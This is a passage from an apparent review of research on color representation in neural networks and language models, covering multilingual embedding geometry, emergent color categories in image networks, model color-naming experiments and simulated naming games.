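Color also violates the theory's main assumption, that each event has its own distinct record. Many different spectra look identical to a person, and many distinguishable shades share a name. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof fails in such cases. They suggest that the records would then align only as far as their shared information allows, and note that touch could convey an object's shape but not its color. Outside color, their measure of agreement between vision and language models rises as the models improve but reaches only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a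 real difference.

### Languages that agree with one another

If text leads models toward the color space people see, descriptions in different languages should produce the same arrangement of colors. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (October 2026). They separated the question of whether a model's arrangement of colors matches CIELAB from the question of whether it is the same across languages.

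The study examined five text-only models (two versions of Google's Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and PaliGemma 2, which also accepts images. The models have between 26 and 42 layers. The first dataset contains 8,521 plain color descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green". The second contains 21,364 more inventive names in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". The third consists of 122 Munsell chips.

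Their main measure, centered kernel alignment, is another way to compare tables of distances. It converts each distance into a similarity and adjusts the tables so that a general tendency for everything to look alike doesn't count. It then multiplies the matching entries of the two tables, K and L, and adds up the results:

alignment = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The table below shows the match to CIELAB at the best and last layers, using English descriptions from the first dataset. It also shows the match between languages at the initial embeddings (layer 0) and the last layer.

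| Model | Match to CIELAB, best → last | Match between languages, initial → last |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.20 → 0.04 | 0.60 → 0.30 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.22 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.71 → 0.56 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.22 → 0.05 | 0.66 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.19 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 0.29 |

Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a color geometry that is partly universal across languages but not strongly tied to perception. They argue that the languages agree because they use color words in similar patterns, which a model can learn without learning which colors look alike. If so, agreement between two systems does not show that either has captured the structure of color as people see it.

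The gap between the two columns probably exaggerates the difference, because the languages are compared on smaller sets of colors, which tend to raise this measure. When the researchers cut the English data to 122 descriptions, the best match to CIELAB rose to between 0.20 and 0.26. The initial embeddings also reflect spelling. Portuguese speakers in the first dataset sometimes wrote "navy", and two languages that share a word will automatically agree about it. The researchers attribute some of the early agreement to shared fragments of words.

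According to the study's summary, the match to CIELAB peaks in intermediate layers, but in its detailed results the peak is mostly at layer 0 or 1. The early peak suggests that the relations between colors are mostly stored in the embeddings of individual words, and that later layers, which prepare the model to predict the next word, obscure them. An intermediate peak would have suggested that the models compute these relations as they process a description.

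Wording also makes a large difference. English descriptions that included a basic color term, such as "bright red", had a best match of 0.31 to 0.41, compared with at most 0.10 for those without one, such as "dull teal". This helps reconcile the study with Abdou and colleagues' results, which came from 18 common color words. Text-trained models seem to arrange the best-known color words roughly as people see the colors, but they do much worse with the full range of descriptions.

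The embeddings can contain color information even when the match in distances is weak. Simple classifiers trained on them could tell warm colors from cool ones with up to 96.7% accuracy. The researchers also report that accuracy is highest in the layers that best match CIELAB, with a correlation of 0.70 in one case. That case is not typical, since only 12.5% of 120 such correlations were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

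### Borders in networks trained on images

Networks trained on images get far more direct information about color than networks trained on text, and they can learn from it without color words. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, asked whether one such network, ResNet-18, had borders between color categories. It had been trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object.

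The researchers adapted the classic experiment with pigeons. They replaced the network's last step, which names the object, with a new classifier and left everything else unchanged. They trained the classifier to sort pictures of a colored word on a grey background into a few classes, each covering a narrow band of hues. Then they tested it on the whole hue circle to find where it switched from one class to the next. They repeated this with the training bands in 150 slightly different positions and with four to nine classes, which required 900 classifiers.

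The borders mostly stayed where they were when the bands moved, and about seven positions stood out. If the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, the borders should have moved with the bands. The pattern overlapped by 74% with a simulation of a network trained directly on seven color categories, and by 48% with a simulation in which the borders moved freely. It differed significantly from both, so the network was more categorical than continuous, but not purely categorical.

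A second method produced nearly the same borders from scratch. The researchers generated 100 random sets of seven borders and measured how quickly the network could learn to treat the colors between neighboring borders as one class. Learning should be fastest when no class straddles a real border. They kept the best sets, combined them into new ones and repeated this for 40 generations. The final sets agreed with the first experiment except between green and turquoise, where the first experiment's border was also indistinct.

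Ten people then did a similar matching task, and their color borders were arranged much like the network's. Both had narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad green category. The similarity is suggestive, but the statistical test checked only whether the people agreed with one another, and two of the ten had co-written the study.

Learning to recognize objects may be what produces the human-like borders. The same type of network did not develop them when trained on the same photographs to distinguish natural scenes from artificial ones. But that task has two possible answers instead of 1,000, so it may just be easier. De Vries and colleagues also found that k-means clustering of the photographs' colors explained some of the borders, which is consistent with Yendrikhovskij's theory. Nobody taught the network any color words, but people took the photographs and decided which objects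 it should distinguish.

*Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) compared networks with human color naming more directly, using an odd-one-out task. For each network, a simple classifier learned to pick, from four pictures, the one whose shape had a different color. The test then used four pictures with no correct answer: two showed the chip being tested, and the other two showed the focal colors of two human categories, such as green and blue. If the classifier picked the blue picture as the odd one out, the chip counted as closer to green. Akbarinia repeated this with all 28 pairs of eight focal colors and thousands of shapes, then compared the winning category for each of 209 chips with human naming data.

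| System | Chips in the same category as for people |
|---|---|
| Best of the 2D-task, 3D-task and semantic networks | 82% |
| Worst of these networks | 16% |
| Best network trained only to recognize objects | 76% |
| CLIP, image part only | 89% |
| CLIP, with color words | 95% |
| Nearest focal color by RGB distance | 68% |

The last row is the baseline for judging the others. A program that only assigns each chip to the nearest focal color in raw RGB values already agrees with people on 68% of chips, and one of the two object-recognition networks did no better. The experimenter supplies the eight human focal colors, which determines much of the categorization before the network is involved. Most of the agreement therefore needs no trained network, although Akbarinia takes the results to mean that vision alone accounts for about 80% of human color categories. When Akbarinia counted only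 confident answers, however, the networks' scores held up, while the RGB program's score fell sharply.

CLIP learned to match images with captions, which included a great many color words. Its advantage probably comes from those words, even when only the image part is tested. *Alignment and Refinement* (Gokan and Shapiro, 2026), a conference abstract, suggests how this might work. Gokan and Shapiro compared 21 networks trained with and without language and found that language strengthened faint color distinctions that the image-only networks already had, rather than creating new ones. In the first layer of most networks, the categories centered on cyan, magenta and yellow, of which only yellow is among the usual human focal colors. They attribute these centers to the statistics of the images.

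The first two rows of the table come from 24 networks that had the same design and training images, mostly of indoor scenes, and differed only in their task. Networks that classified objects or scenes came closest to human color categories, followed by those that estimated depth or other three-dimensional features. Networks trained on two-dimensional, low-level tasks, such as finding edges or removing noise, were near chance. These results suggest that a network's color categories depend on what it uses color for, and they are better evidence of this than the earlier comparison of objects and scenes.

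### Distances that differ from people's

A network that divides colors into categories as humans do may still represent the similarities between colors differently. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues, 2023) compared several networks with a much simpler program based on wavelets, fixed mathematical filters that respond to patterns of different sizes. For pictures of plain colored squares, the wavelet program's similarities had a rank correlation of 0.95 with those in a color space designed to match human vision. The correlation was 0.5 for a network trained to recognize objects, which represented red, green and blue as too similar to one another, and 0.42 for a vision transformer, a newer design trained for a similar task.

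The researchers then showed 100 people two pairs of colors at a time and asked which pair's colors were more alike. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each system agreed with the majority. Guessing would give 50%.

| System | All 200 comparisons | 96 made up only of disputed pairs | The other 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 46.5% | 38.5% | 53.8% |
| Object-recognition network | 56.5% | 40.6% | 71.1% |
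| Network trained to imitate artistic styles | 66% | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| Wavelet program | 71% | 66.6% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose 140 of the 200 color pairs because the object-recognition network and the wavelet program strongly disagreed about them, so the first column probably makes that network look worse than it is. In the last column, where at least one pair was not disputed, the network was only about six points behind. The transformer did badly throughout. For typical colors, the correlations from the plain squares are a fairer measure, and the networks are still well behind on them.

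This seems to conflict with de Vries and colleagues' result, since both studies used a ResNet trained to recognize objects. Their methods may explain the difference. De Vries and colleagues trained a classifier, which can rely mainly on the color information in the network. Nadler and colleagues used raw distances, which give equal weight to everything else in the embedding.

### Graded and overlapping categories

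All these comparisons use either distances or sharp categories, but people often see a color as partly red and partly brown. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, July 2026) tested networks against graded categories. Its human reference was COLIBRI, a model based on a survey of 2,496 people. COLIBRI has 86 overlapping categories, most of which combine a hue, a saturation level and an intensity level. A color's membership in a category is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of these features. A color that fits the hue perfectly but the other two only by half has a membership of 0.25.

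The researchers showed the 330 chips to eleven image networks, both as flat patches and as shaded spheres. They grouped each network's embeddings with k-means and scored how well the groups matched COLIBRI's categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. They also correlated the distances between each network's embeddings with the distances between the graded memberships.

Some of that correlation is bound to come from ordinary color similarity, since colors that look alike also belong to similar categories. To remove this part, the researchers calculated a partial correlation:

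p = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)]

Here r₁ is the correlation between the network and COLIBRI, r₂ between the network and CIELAB, and r₃ between COLIBRI and CIELAB. If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.6 and r₃ is 0.7, p is about 0.32, so roughly half the apparent agreement between the network and COLIBRI remains. The table gives the results for spheres.

| How the networks learned | Category match | Graded match | Graded match beyond CIELAB |
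|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden parts of images (2 networks) | 0.32–0.36 | 0.67 | 0.46–0.47 |
| Matching their own outputs for different views of an image (2) | 0.28–0.35 | 0.55–0.58 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Predicting object labels (2) | 0.29–0.33 | 0.46–0.56 | 0.16–0.24 |
| Matching images with text (5) | 0.27–0.34 | 0.44–0.56 | −0.03–0.28 |

The networks differed little in their category scores but a lot in their graded scores. Masked autoencoders, which are trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, clearly led on both graded measures, and they were the only networks whose graded match did not decline toward the last layer. Igali and Shamoi suggest that a network trained to reproduce pixels has to preserve exact colors. In ordinary photographs, masked autoencoders represented the background's color about as well as the main object's, while networks trained with text favored the object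 by 12 to 14 percentage points.

However, the masked autoencoder's lead may come from RGB values rather than human categories. COLIBRI calculates hue, saturation and intensity from RGB values, which a masked autoencoder learns to reproduce. The partial correlation removes similarity in CIELAB but not in RGB, so some of the remaining agreement could come from RGB. Repeating the analysis with RGB distances removed as well would help settle this. The researchers point out that the networks also differ in their training data and other details.

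The ranking also depends on which human data the networks are compared with. In a study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi that Igali and Shamoi cite, CLIP came closest of sixteen networks to people's direct judgments of similarity. In Akbarinia's experiment, unlike theirs, a network trained to reproduce images was among those that failed to form human-like categories.

### Why distances do not fix the boundaries

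Even if a network's distances between colors matched human ones perfectly, they would not by themselves determine where one category ends and the next begins. For example, six hues evenly spaced around a circle can be divided between two words, each covering three neighbors, in three ways, and the distances favor none of them. Real color space is less regular, but it still allows many divisions that are about equally good, as Carlsson and colleagues' random naming systems showed.

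The distances also don't determine how many categories there should be. In the experiments with image networks, the researchers decided this. De Vries and colleagues chose the number of classes for each classifier, and Akbarinia supplied eight focal colors.

A small difference in similarity can then change the category. If one network rates a turquoise chip as 51% blue and 49% green, and another rates it as 49% blue and 51% green, they put the chip in different categories despite nearly identical ratings. Akbarinia found signs of this. Across the layers of the object-recognition and CLIP networks, the graded responses had an average correlation of 0.63, while the winning categories matched for 54% of chips. These averages are weak evidence because a correlation and a percentage are not directly comparable. The 24 networks trained on different tasks give a clearer example. Apart from those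 trained on flat, low-level tasks, their graded responses correlated at about 0.65, but they often disagreed about the winning category.

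## How language models name colors

Distances inside a network don't show where its category boundaries are, but an experimenter can look for the boundaries directly by asking a language model to name every chip on the grid. The answers form a map like those of the World Color Survey (WCS). How well the map matches English depends on the model, how the experimenter presents the colors, and which words the model may use.

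### Colors as web codes

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gave colors to OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as hex codes, which web designers use to write a color's three sRGB values. The code #FF0000 means maximum red and no green or blue.

The researchers first asked the models to rate how similar each pair of colors was, after showing them three human ratings as examples. The colors were 14 spectral colors from a classic experiment, given as hex codes. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. When the researchers arranged a slightly larger set of colors so that the ones GPT-4 rated as similar lay close together, the colors formed the familiar color wheel. GPT-4 might have encountered the classic data in training, but it did just as well on musical pitch (0.92), for which the researchers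 had collected new human ratings.

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but its lead over the two older models was no larger for color than for pitch. The researchers therefore attribute the lead to richer text rather than to images.

For the naming task, the researchers asked GPT-4 for 15 basic colors and used those as the allowed names. GPT-4 then named each of the 330 chips ten times, with the list in a new order each time. The older models and 103 English speakers did the same kind of task, and the researchers repeated it in Russian with 51 speakers. They compared the resulting color maps using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently two maps group the same pairs of chips together and separate the same pairs. Identical maps score 1, and maps that agree only as often as expected by chance score about 0.

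| Compared with the study's own participants | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| English speakers in an earlier laboratory study | 0.73–0.75 | – |

The last row is a realistic maximum, since two groups of people do not match perfectly either. GPT-4 was well below it, partly because it overused turquoise, which was its main name for 46 chips but people's main name for only 15.

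In Russian, GPT-4 separated light blue (*goluboi*) from dark blue (*sinii*), as Russian speakers do, but it put the boundary in a different place. It called 33 chips *goluboi* and 18 *sinii*, while people called 26 *goluboi* and 29 *sinii*. The model categorized the same color codes differently depending on the language of the question, as one would expect if it had learned its categories from what people write in each language.

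### Thirty-nine models on the same grid

Imel and Zaslavsky tested far more models on English, 39 in all, from six families: Gemini, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Olmo 2 and the much older GPT-2. The open models ranged from about 0.2 billion to 70 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. Many came in two versions, a base model that only continues text and an instruction-tuned model trained further to carry out requests.

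Each model named one chip at a time, in random order and with no record of its earlier answers. The text version of the prompt contained the question "What color is this", three sRGB values between 0 and 1, and an instruction to choose from 14 names: the eleven basic terms plus peach, lavender and maroon. The list came from Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown's earlier study of American English speakers, which also supplied the human map for comparison.

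The researchers first repeated the prompt up to ten times until a model produced one of the 14 allowed names. Among the open models, only the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B did this well enough. For all the open models, the researchers instead calculated the probability that each name would come next and took the answer from those probabilities.

No model reproduced the English map exactly. Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B came close, in normalized information distance (NID) and in their balance of complexity and accuracy. Many others conveyed less information about color than English does. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest open model in the study, matched English poorly even though it could answer in the required form. Many base models and some small instruction-tuned ones produced maps with no coherent categories.

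Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally did better. The effect of size is hard to isolate because models from different families also differ in their training data and design. The effect of instruction tuning is easier to isolate because a base model and its tuned version share most of their training. But a base model may continue a question with another question instead of answering it, so it could score badly even if its color categories are good.

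Imel and Zaslavsky ran the naming task on copies of the Olmo 2 32B base model that its developers had saved at different points in training and published. During the first stage, which used up to 6 trillion pieces of text, the model's agreement with English rose only slightly, and only near the end. Agreement jumped within the first 1,000 steps of the second stage, which used a smaller, curated collection that included academic writing and examples of instructions with answers.

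A gain this fast suggests that the model had already learned much of the necessary information and then became able to use it. The instruction examples may not account for the whole gain, because the rest of the text also changed. For this analysis, the researchers also added "rgb=" before the numbers, because they had found that this hint could improve performance. A model that performs poorly without being told what the numbers represent may still have learned the color names.

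Two models that failed to match English had maps that looked like that of Mayoruna, one of the WCS languages. They were the instruction-tuned Olmo 2 32B, and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B when it saw colored patches. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may have human-like categories even though they do not have the English ones. The resemblance is weak evidence for this, since most of Carlsson and colleagues' random systems also resembled some WCS language. A model that merges several English categories will tend to have a few broad ones, as many WCS languages do.

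### Patches and unfamiliar coordinates

Imel and Zaslavsky found that smaller models that accept images named colors better when given a colored square than when given three numbers. Larger models did no better with the square, and some did worse. A possible reason is that the numbers give the color exactly, whereas an image network processes the square before the language model receives it and may discard some of the color information.

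Imel and Zaslavsky also gave the four best models CIELAB coordinates instead of sRGB. All four did worse, and their maps became much noisier. The researchers consider this a key difference between how language models and people represent color, since distances in CIELAB are closer to the differences people see.

That conclusion seems too strong. A standard formula converts one set of coordinates into the other, so both identify the same color, and a person who had only the numbers would struggle with either. Web pages often list sRGB codes next to color names, but CIELAB coordinates are much rarer. The models may also have mistaken the CIELAB coordinates for sRGB values. The red in the study's sample prompt has sRGB values of about 0.74, 0.13 and 0.20, which convert to CIELAB coordinates of about 41, 60 and 30. Read as sRGB values out of 255, 41, 60 and 30 would be a very dark green. The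 sample prompt did not name its coordinate system, and if the CIELAB version did not either, this mistake would be easy to make.

Later work shows that models can make some sensible use of CIELAB. In *ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026), two newer models received a color in these coordinates and an instruction such as "make it somewhat more red". They often changed the color in the right direction, and by more when the wording was stronger, but the sizes of the changes were odd. Qwen3-14B put "a little", "somewhat" and "much" in the right order but did not space them as a person would. "A little" more red typically meant 1.1 units, "somewhat" 6.8 and "much" 76.3, which is enough to turn a grey into a vivid pinkish red.

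### Letting models choose their own words

A vision-language model combines an image network with a language model so that it can answer questions about pictures. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara et al., 2025) examines how such models name colors without a list of names to choose from. The abstract mentions five models, but the paper gives results for six, all of them open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

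In the first test, the language models named each of the 330 chips with a single word. An earlier study had used 111 of these chips as clear examples of the basic colors, and the models gave 83% to 100% of them the same name as people did. On the full grid, the models' answers were compared with those of two computer models of human naming, and agreement was between 64% and 83%. Those two models make errors of their own, and the additional chips include the borderline colors that people also disagree about.

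The main experiment used 957 colors from a large online survey, which cover more of color space than the usual grid. Each model received each color 100 times as a plain square and could give any everyday name, including phrases such as "light blue". The models had 21 names in common: the eleven basic terms plus beige, coral, lavender, magenta, maroon, olive, peach, tan, teal and turquoise. These names made up about 68% of the answers.

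Models differed widely in how often they used the shared names. GLM-4.1V and MiniCPM-V 4.5 used them for more than 88% of their answers, while Qwen2.5 and JanusPro used them for only about half. The other names were mostly basic terms with a modifier. A larger vocabulary could also come with less consistency. GLM-4.1V had 24 names that it gave to at least one color in all 100 attempts, while Qwen2.5 had two.

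Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that the shared names stand for perceptual categories that emerge naturally when a model learns from images and text, but their evidence does not establish this. Two models can both use the word "teal" and apply it to different colors. All of the models had also learned from English text in which these 21 words are common, so the simplest explanation is that they inherited the vocabulary from that text.

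A further experiment compared InternVL models of several sizes, which use the same image network but different language models. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, used the 21 shared names in 73% of its answers. The share fell to 60% at 8 billion parameters and rose to 79% at 14 billion. "Brown" made up 10% of the smallest model's answers but only 3% at 8 billion. The language component can therefore change the names a model gives to the same visual information, although these figures do not measure which model was closest to people.

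The models' color names also depended on the object in the picture. When computer-generated objects in the same 957 colors replaced the plain squares, Qwen2.5's use of the shared names rose from 55% to 90%. InternVL3 added a modifier to about 54% of its color names for a sofa but only 6% for a cube. A map made from plain squares may therefore be a poor guide to how these models name colors in ordinary pictures.

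### Languages other than English

Gomez-Villa and colleagues repeated the free-naming task in nine more languages. The models shared 22 color names in Chinese, 13 in Spanish, 9 in German, 8 in Russian, 7 each in Italian and Portuguese, and 6 each in French, Japanese and Korean. The researchers attribute these differences to training data dominated by English and Chinese.

That is probably right, but the count exaggerates the gap. A name counts only if it appears in every model's answers, so one model that is weak in a language can remove most of the list. The six shared French names do not include *vert*, but green was the most common color in the French answers, so the models clearly have a French category for it.

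*Colour in Translation* (Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides a better human standard for some languages. The researchers collected names for 600 colors, including dull ones, from speakers of American English, British English, French, Greek and Himba, an unwritten language of Namibia, who answered in their own words. They used a statistical model to estimate the smallest set of names that covers all of color space in each language. The estimates depend on the method. They settled on 47 names for American English, but three alternative models gave 32, 35 and 40. Every method gave Himba far fewer names than the other languages. The Himba word *burou* alone covers colors that have nine names in American English, from navy blue to turquoise.

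The researchers used these data to test Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. They asked it to translate color names and then to give the best RGB example of each translated word. The table shows the average distance between the model's examples and the best examples from the human data, measured in a newer color space that serves the same purpose as CIELAB. The researchers count a distance above 10 as a very large difference.

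| Language of the translated names | Names needed to cover color space | Average error of Claude's examples |
|---|---|---|
| American English | 47 | 16.9 |
| British English | 32 | 19.3 |
| French | 27 | 16.9 |
| Greek | 32 | 18.6 |
| Himba | 7 | 28.1 |

Claude mostly gave the same example color in every language. For blue, it answered RGB 0, 0, 255 in English, French and Greek, although the Greek word *ble* means only dark blue. It gave examples for Himba words when translating into Himba, but it failed to translate Himba words into other languages, so the researchers left out that half of the test.

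Mylonas and colleagues conclude that Claude assigns every language's words to one set of universal colors. This fits its identical answers across languages but doesn't explain its errors in English, the language it should know best. Those errors may come from the wording of the request. In web design, 0, 0, 255 is the standard code for "blue", so it is a natural reply to a request for RGB values, but few people would pick such an extreme color as a typical blue. GPT-4 used both of Russian's words for blue, which shows that a model can follow a language's own categories when asked to name a given color. Claude gave only one example for each word, which doesn't show where its categories begin and end, so we can't tell whether it would have done the same.

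The reverse task, giving the color for a name, is hard to score. Loyola and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B for the colors behind 1,000 names from a public website, and its first guesses were on average 42 CIELAB units from the recorded colors. But the names included "dreamy kiss" and "celestial mistress", and each recorded color was just one that the website's users had attached to the name.

### Models from 2026

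The main naming studies used models from 2025 or earlier, which newer models have since surpassed. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (Yue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those three were the leading companies' models in April 2026 but are no longer their best. In one task, the models used the eleven basic color terms to name eight patches from a standard photographic color chart, shown as they would appear under five lights ranging from yellowish to bluish.

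Under the daylight setting, each model gave the expected name to only two or three of the eight patches, and nearly all of them missed yellow, purple and brown. The expected name was that of the nearest reference color in CIELAB. Nobody had asked people to name the patches, so the expected names may not match the ones people would use. They are also suspect because models from several companies nearly all missed the same three colors. GPT-5.4 could evidently tell many colors apart, since it judged correctly in 22 of 24 cases which of two pairs of colors differed more.

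The models usually kept the same name for a patch when the light changed, but this consistency can also be misleading. The smallest Qwen model was consistent partly because it called almost every warm-colored patch brown. The study is too small, and its standard too uncertain, to show whether newer models name colors more like people do. Showing that would require testing the full grid and comparing the models with human speakers.

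### How the task shapes the answers

A fixed list of names can create agreement because it gives the model the human categories in advance. It also produces a complete map from a model that might never have answered with a color word. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, by Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), 162 models of the same type as CLIP had to match 100 words to the 480 colors of a board game. The models did well on foods and plants, but for abstract words they often chose the same blue. An experimenter who saw only these forced answers might think the models associated those words with blue, when they may have had no real preference.

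A list of color names can also hide disagreement between models and humans. GPT-4's overuse of turquoise was visible only because turquoise was one of the 15 names. Imel and Zaslavsky's list had no such word, so a model with the same tendency would have had to label those chips green or blue, and its map might have looked misleadingly human.

Free naming avoids supplying the categories but can hide agreement. If one model calls a chip "blue" and another calls it "light blue", a simple count records a disagreement, although both may classify the chip as a kind of blue. The experimenter has to decide whether to remove modifiers such as "light", and that decision can change the result considerably.

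People seem less sensitive than models to the format. The English speakers in Marjieh and colleagues' study chose color names from a list online, and their map agreed about equally well with the maps of laboratory participants who named colors freely (0.75) and of those who chose from a different list (0.73). If a model's categories were this stable, they should change little when the model names colors freely instead of choosing from a list, or when it is given color patches instead of numbers.

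Presenting colors as numbers makes the task easier for reasons that have little to do with perception, since distances in RGB alone reproduced much of human naming in Akbarinia's experiment. Still, the best models must have generalized from codes they had seen, because Imel and Zaslavsky's prompts gave values to eight decimal places, such as 0.73579176, and these exact numbers are unlikely to appear beside a color name anywhere on the web. But the names the models had learned for those other codes came from people, so even the close match between Gemini 2.0 and English speakers derives from human naming.

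## Color categories that artificial learners develop themselves

Letting artificial learners with no color words develop their own is a stricter test than asking a language model for color names. In one version, artificial agents invent words while communicating about colors. In the other, each learner in a chain learns made-up words from the previous learner. If the resulting categories resemble human ones, it is not because anyone taught the learners those categories, though the experimenters may have supplied human information in some other form.

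### A naming game, step by step

In a naming game, one agent, the speaker, sees a color and sends a signal that has no meaning at first. Another agent, the listener, uses the signal to guess the color, and both agents adjust based on whether the guess was right. In 2005 Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme showed that agents playing such games could develop categories and words at the same time. Their agents perceived colors in the CIELAB color space.

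*On the origin of the hierarchy of color names* (Loreto, Mukherjee and Tria, 2012) describes a simpler version, in which each color is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for a position on the visible spectrum. Suppose both agents see colors at 0.3 and 0.5, and only the speaker knows that the target is 0.3. The speaker starts with one category for the whole spectrum, which cannot separate the two colors. It therefore draws a boundary halfway between them, at 0.4, and invents a word for each side, say "bo" and "ti". It sends "bo". The listener doesn't know the word, so the game fails, and the listener adds "bo" to its own category for the target. When a later game succeeds, both agents keep the word that was used for that category and delete their other words for it.

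After many games, each agent has a large number of narrow categories. Their boundaries differ slightly between agents, so a word can spread from one narrow category to its neighbors. Neighbors that share a word form a broader category. Even with up to 10,000 narrow categories, the agents end up with only about 10 to 30 broader ones, and they agree on 90% to 100% of the spectrum.

### Adding human discrimination

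Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns*, used this game to study why unrelated languages name colors in similar ways. The only human information in their simulation was the just noticeable difference for each part of the spectrum, which set the minimum distance between two colors in the same game. For comparison, they also ran simulations with a uniform minimum distance of 0.0143, the human average.

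Each simulated "world" contained 50 separate populations of 50 agents. The researchers measured how far apart the populations' categories were, using Kay and Regier's dispersion score. Dispersion was about 14% higher in worlds without the human pattern. Kay and Regier had found the same difference between real languages and their randomly rotated versions.

The exact match may be partly luck. The simulation places colors on a line of wavelengths, whereas Kay and Regier used the three-dimensional CIELAB space, and changing the simulation's settings changed the results by up to 10%. The score also compares the simulated populations only with one another. A shared sensitivity to wavelength evidently makes separate populations more alike, but dispersion could be low even if their categories were in quite different places from human ones.

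Loreto and colleagues found that populations of 500 agents reached agreement on colors in the order red, magenta-red, violet, green-yellow, blue, orange and cyan, which they compare with Berlin and Kay's sequence. Agents agreed sooner in parts of the spectrum where people are bad at telling wavelengths apart. When the researchers made wavelengths equally easy to tell apart across the spectrum, or reversed the human pattern, the order no longer matched that sequence.

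This order only loosely resembles Berlin and Kay's sequence. Violet comes third here, whereas purple comes late in the 1969 sequence. Loreto and colleagues suggest that early words for red may also cover violet. The model also uses only pure wavelengths, so it has no black, white, brown or pink. How quickly agents agree on a word is only an indirect guide to the order in which languages add words over centuries. *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation* reports a simulation in all three dimensions of color, in which agents with human perceptual constraints again developed different naming patterns from agents with randomized constraints.

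### Neural networks as speakers and listeners

Later researchers replaced these hand-written rules with neural networks. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, trained a speaker and a listener by reinforcement learning, in which a network becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned a reward. The speaker received a chip's CIELAB coordinates and could use up to 50 different words. The listener chose one of the 330 chips, and the reward depended on how similar its choice was to the original, measured with the similarity formula from Regier, Kay and Khetarpal's 2007 score. The researchers also added random noise to the colors, and the agents used fewer words when there was more noise.

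The agents' languages lost about as much information as human languages with the same number of words, but their maps were much less like human ones. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, on which identical maps score 1. The last column is for a program that grouped the chips by their similarity in CIELAB, with no communication.

| Number of words | Human languages with one another | Agents with human languages | CIELAB grouping with human languages |
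|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

At every vocabulary size, the simple grouping was closer to human color categories than the agents' categories were. Communication therefore did not make the categories more human than the color space alone did. Some of the gap may come from the noise, which could have obscured much of the CIELAB information when the vocabulary was small. With few words, the agents also largely failed to separate light from dark, one of the first distinctions human languages make.

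Chaabouni and colleagues used an easier game. The listener saw two chips, the target and one other, and had to pick the target. The speaker had 1,024 words, enough to give every chip its own word. Across games, the researchers varied how different the two chips had to be. They analyzed the 60 runs in which the agents learned to win at least 95% of the time. The languages in these runs were about as efficient as human ones under the information bottleneck (IB) model. Their complexity was between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, nearly the same range as in the World Color Survey (WCS).

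The agents stopped there even though more complex languages would have won more games. The researchers checked this by clustering the chips to build other naming systems. The simplest of these that won every game had a complexity of 3.1 to 5.4 bits, depending on how similar the two chips could be. The most successful agents used 2.2 to 2.7 bits and won 95% to 99% of games.

Chaabouni and colleagues attributed this simplicity to the use of separate words. When they let the speaker send blends of words during training, the languages became more complex, and with the smoothest blends they also became clearly less efficient. Larger speaker networks developed simpler languages, so limited computing power does not explain the simplicity. The researchers conclude that efficient color naming is a general property of communication with discrete signals and does not depend on human biology.

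That conclusion is reasonable about the learners but overstated about the colors. The agents received CIELAB coordinates, and the researchers also used CIELAB to calculate efficiency, so human vision determined which colors counted as similar. Efficiency is also an easy standard to meet, as Carlsson and colleagues showed with randomly generated systems. Chaabouni and colleagues report some differences from human categories as well as important similarities, such as compact regions for each word.

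### What a chain of learners reveals

Iterated learning involves teaching without communication. Each learner sees some labeled colors, then labels all the others. The next learner learns from a small sample of those answers, so it has to guess most of the labels, and its guesses depend on its own biases. Over many generations, these guesses replace the original color categories.

A small example shows how the starting point disappears. Suppose only two languages are possible, A and B, and every learner begins by giving A a probability of 0.8. Each learner gets one example, which points to the language actually in use 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a learner whose example points to B still gives A a probability of

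0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

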